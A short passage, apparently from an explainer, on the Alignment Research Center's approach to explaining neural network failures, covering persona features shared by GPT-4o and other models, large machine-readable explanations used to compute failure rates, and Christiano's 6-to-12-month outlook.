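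The evidence so far is mixed. GPT-4o and four other models have similar persona features, as the first view predicts, but these features concern one type of failure, and researchers still disagree about its mechanism. ARC acknowledges that it has no "periodic table" of the kinds of structure in networks, which fits either view.

ARC's method could also succeed without a short list of mechanisms. ARC expects that an explanation may be as large as the network itself and as hard for people to read, so an algorithm would use it to calculate the failure rate. Developers could then train the network to lower that rate, but engineers couldn't look up the mechanism behind a failure the way they can for a cracked solder joint. Christiano thinks that if this approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
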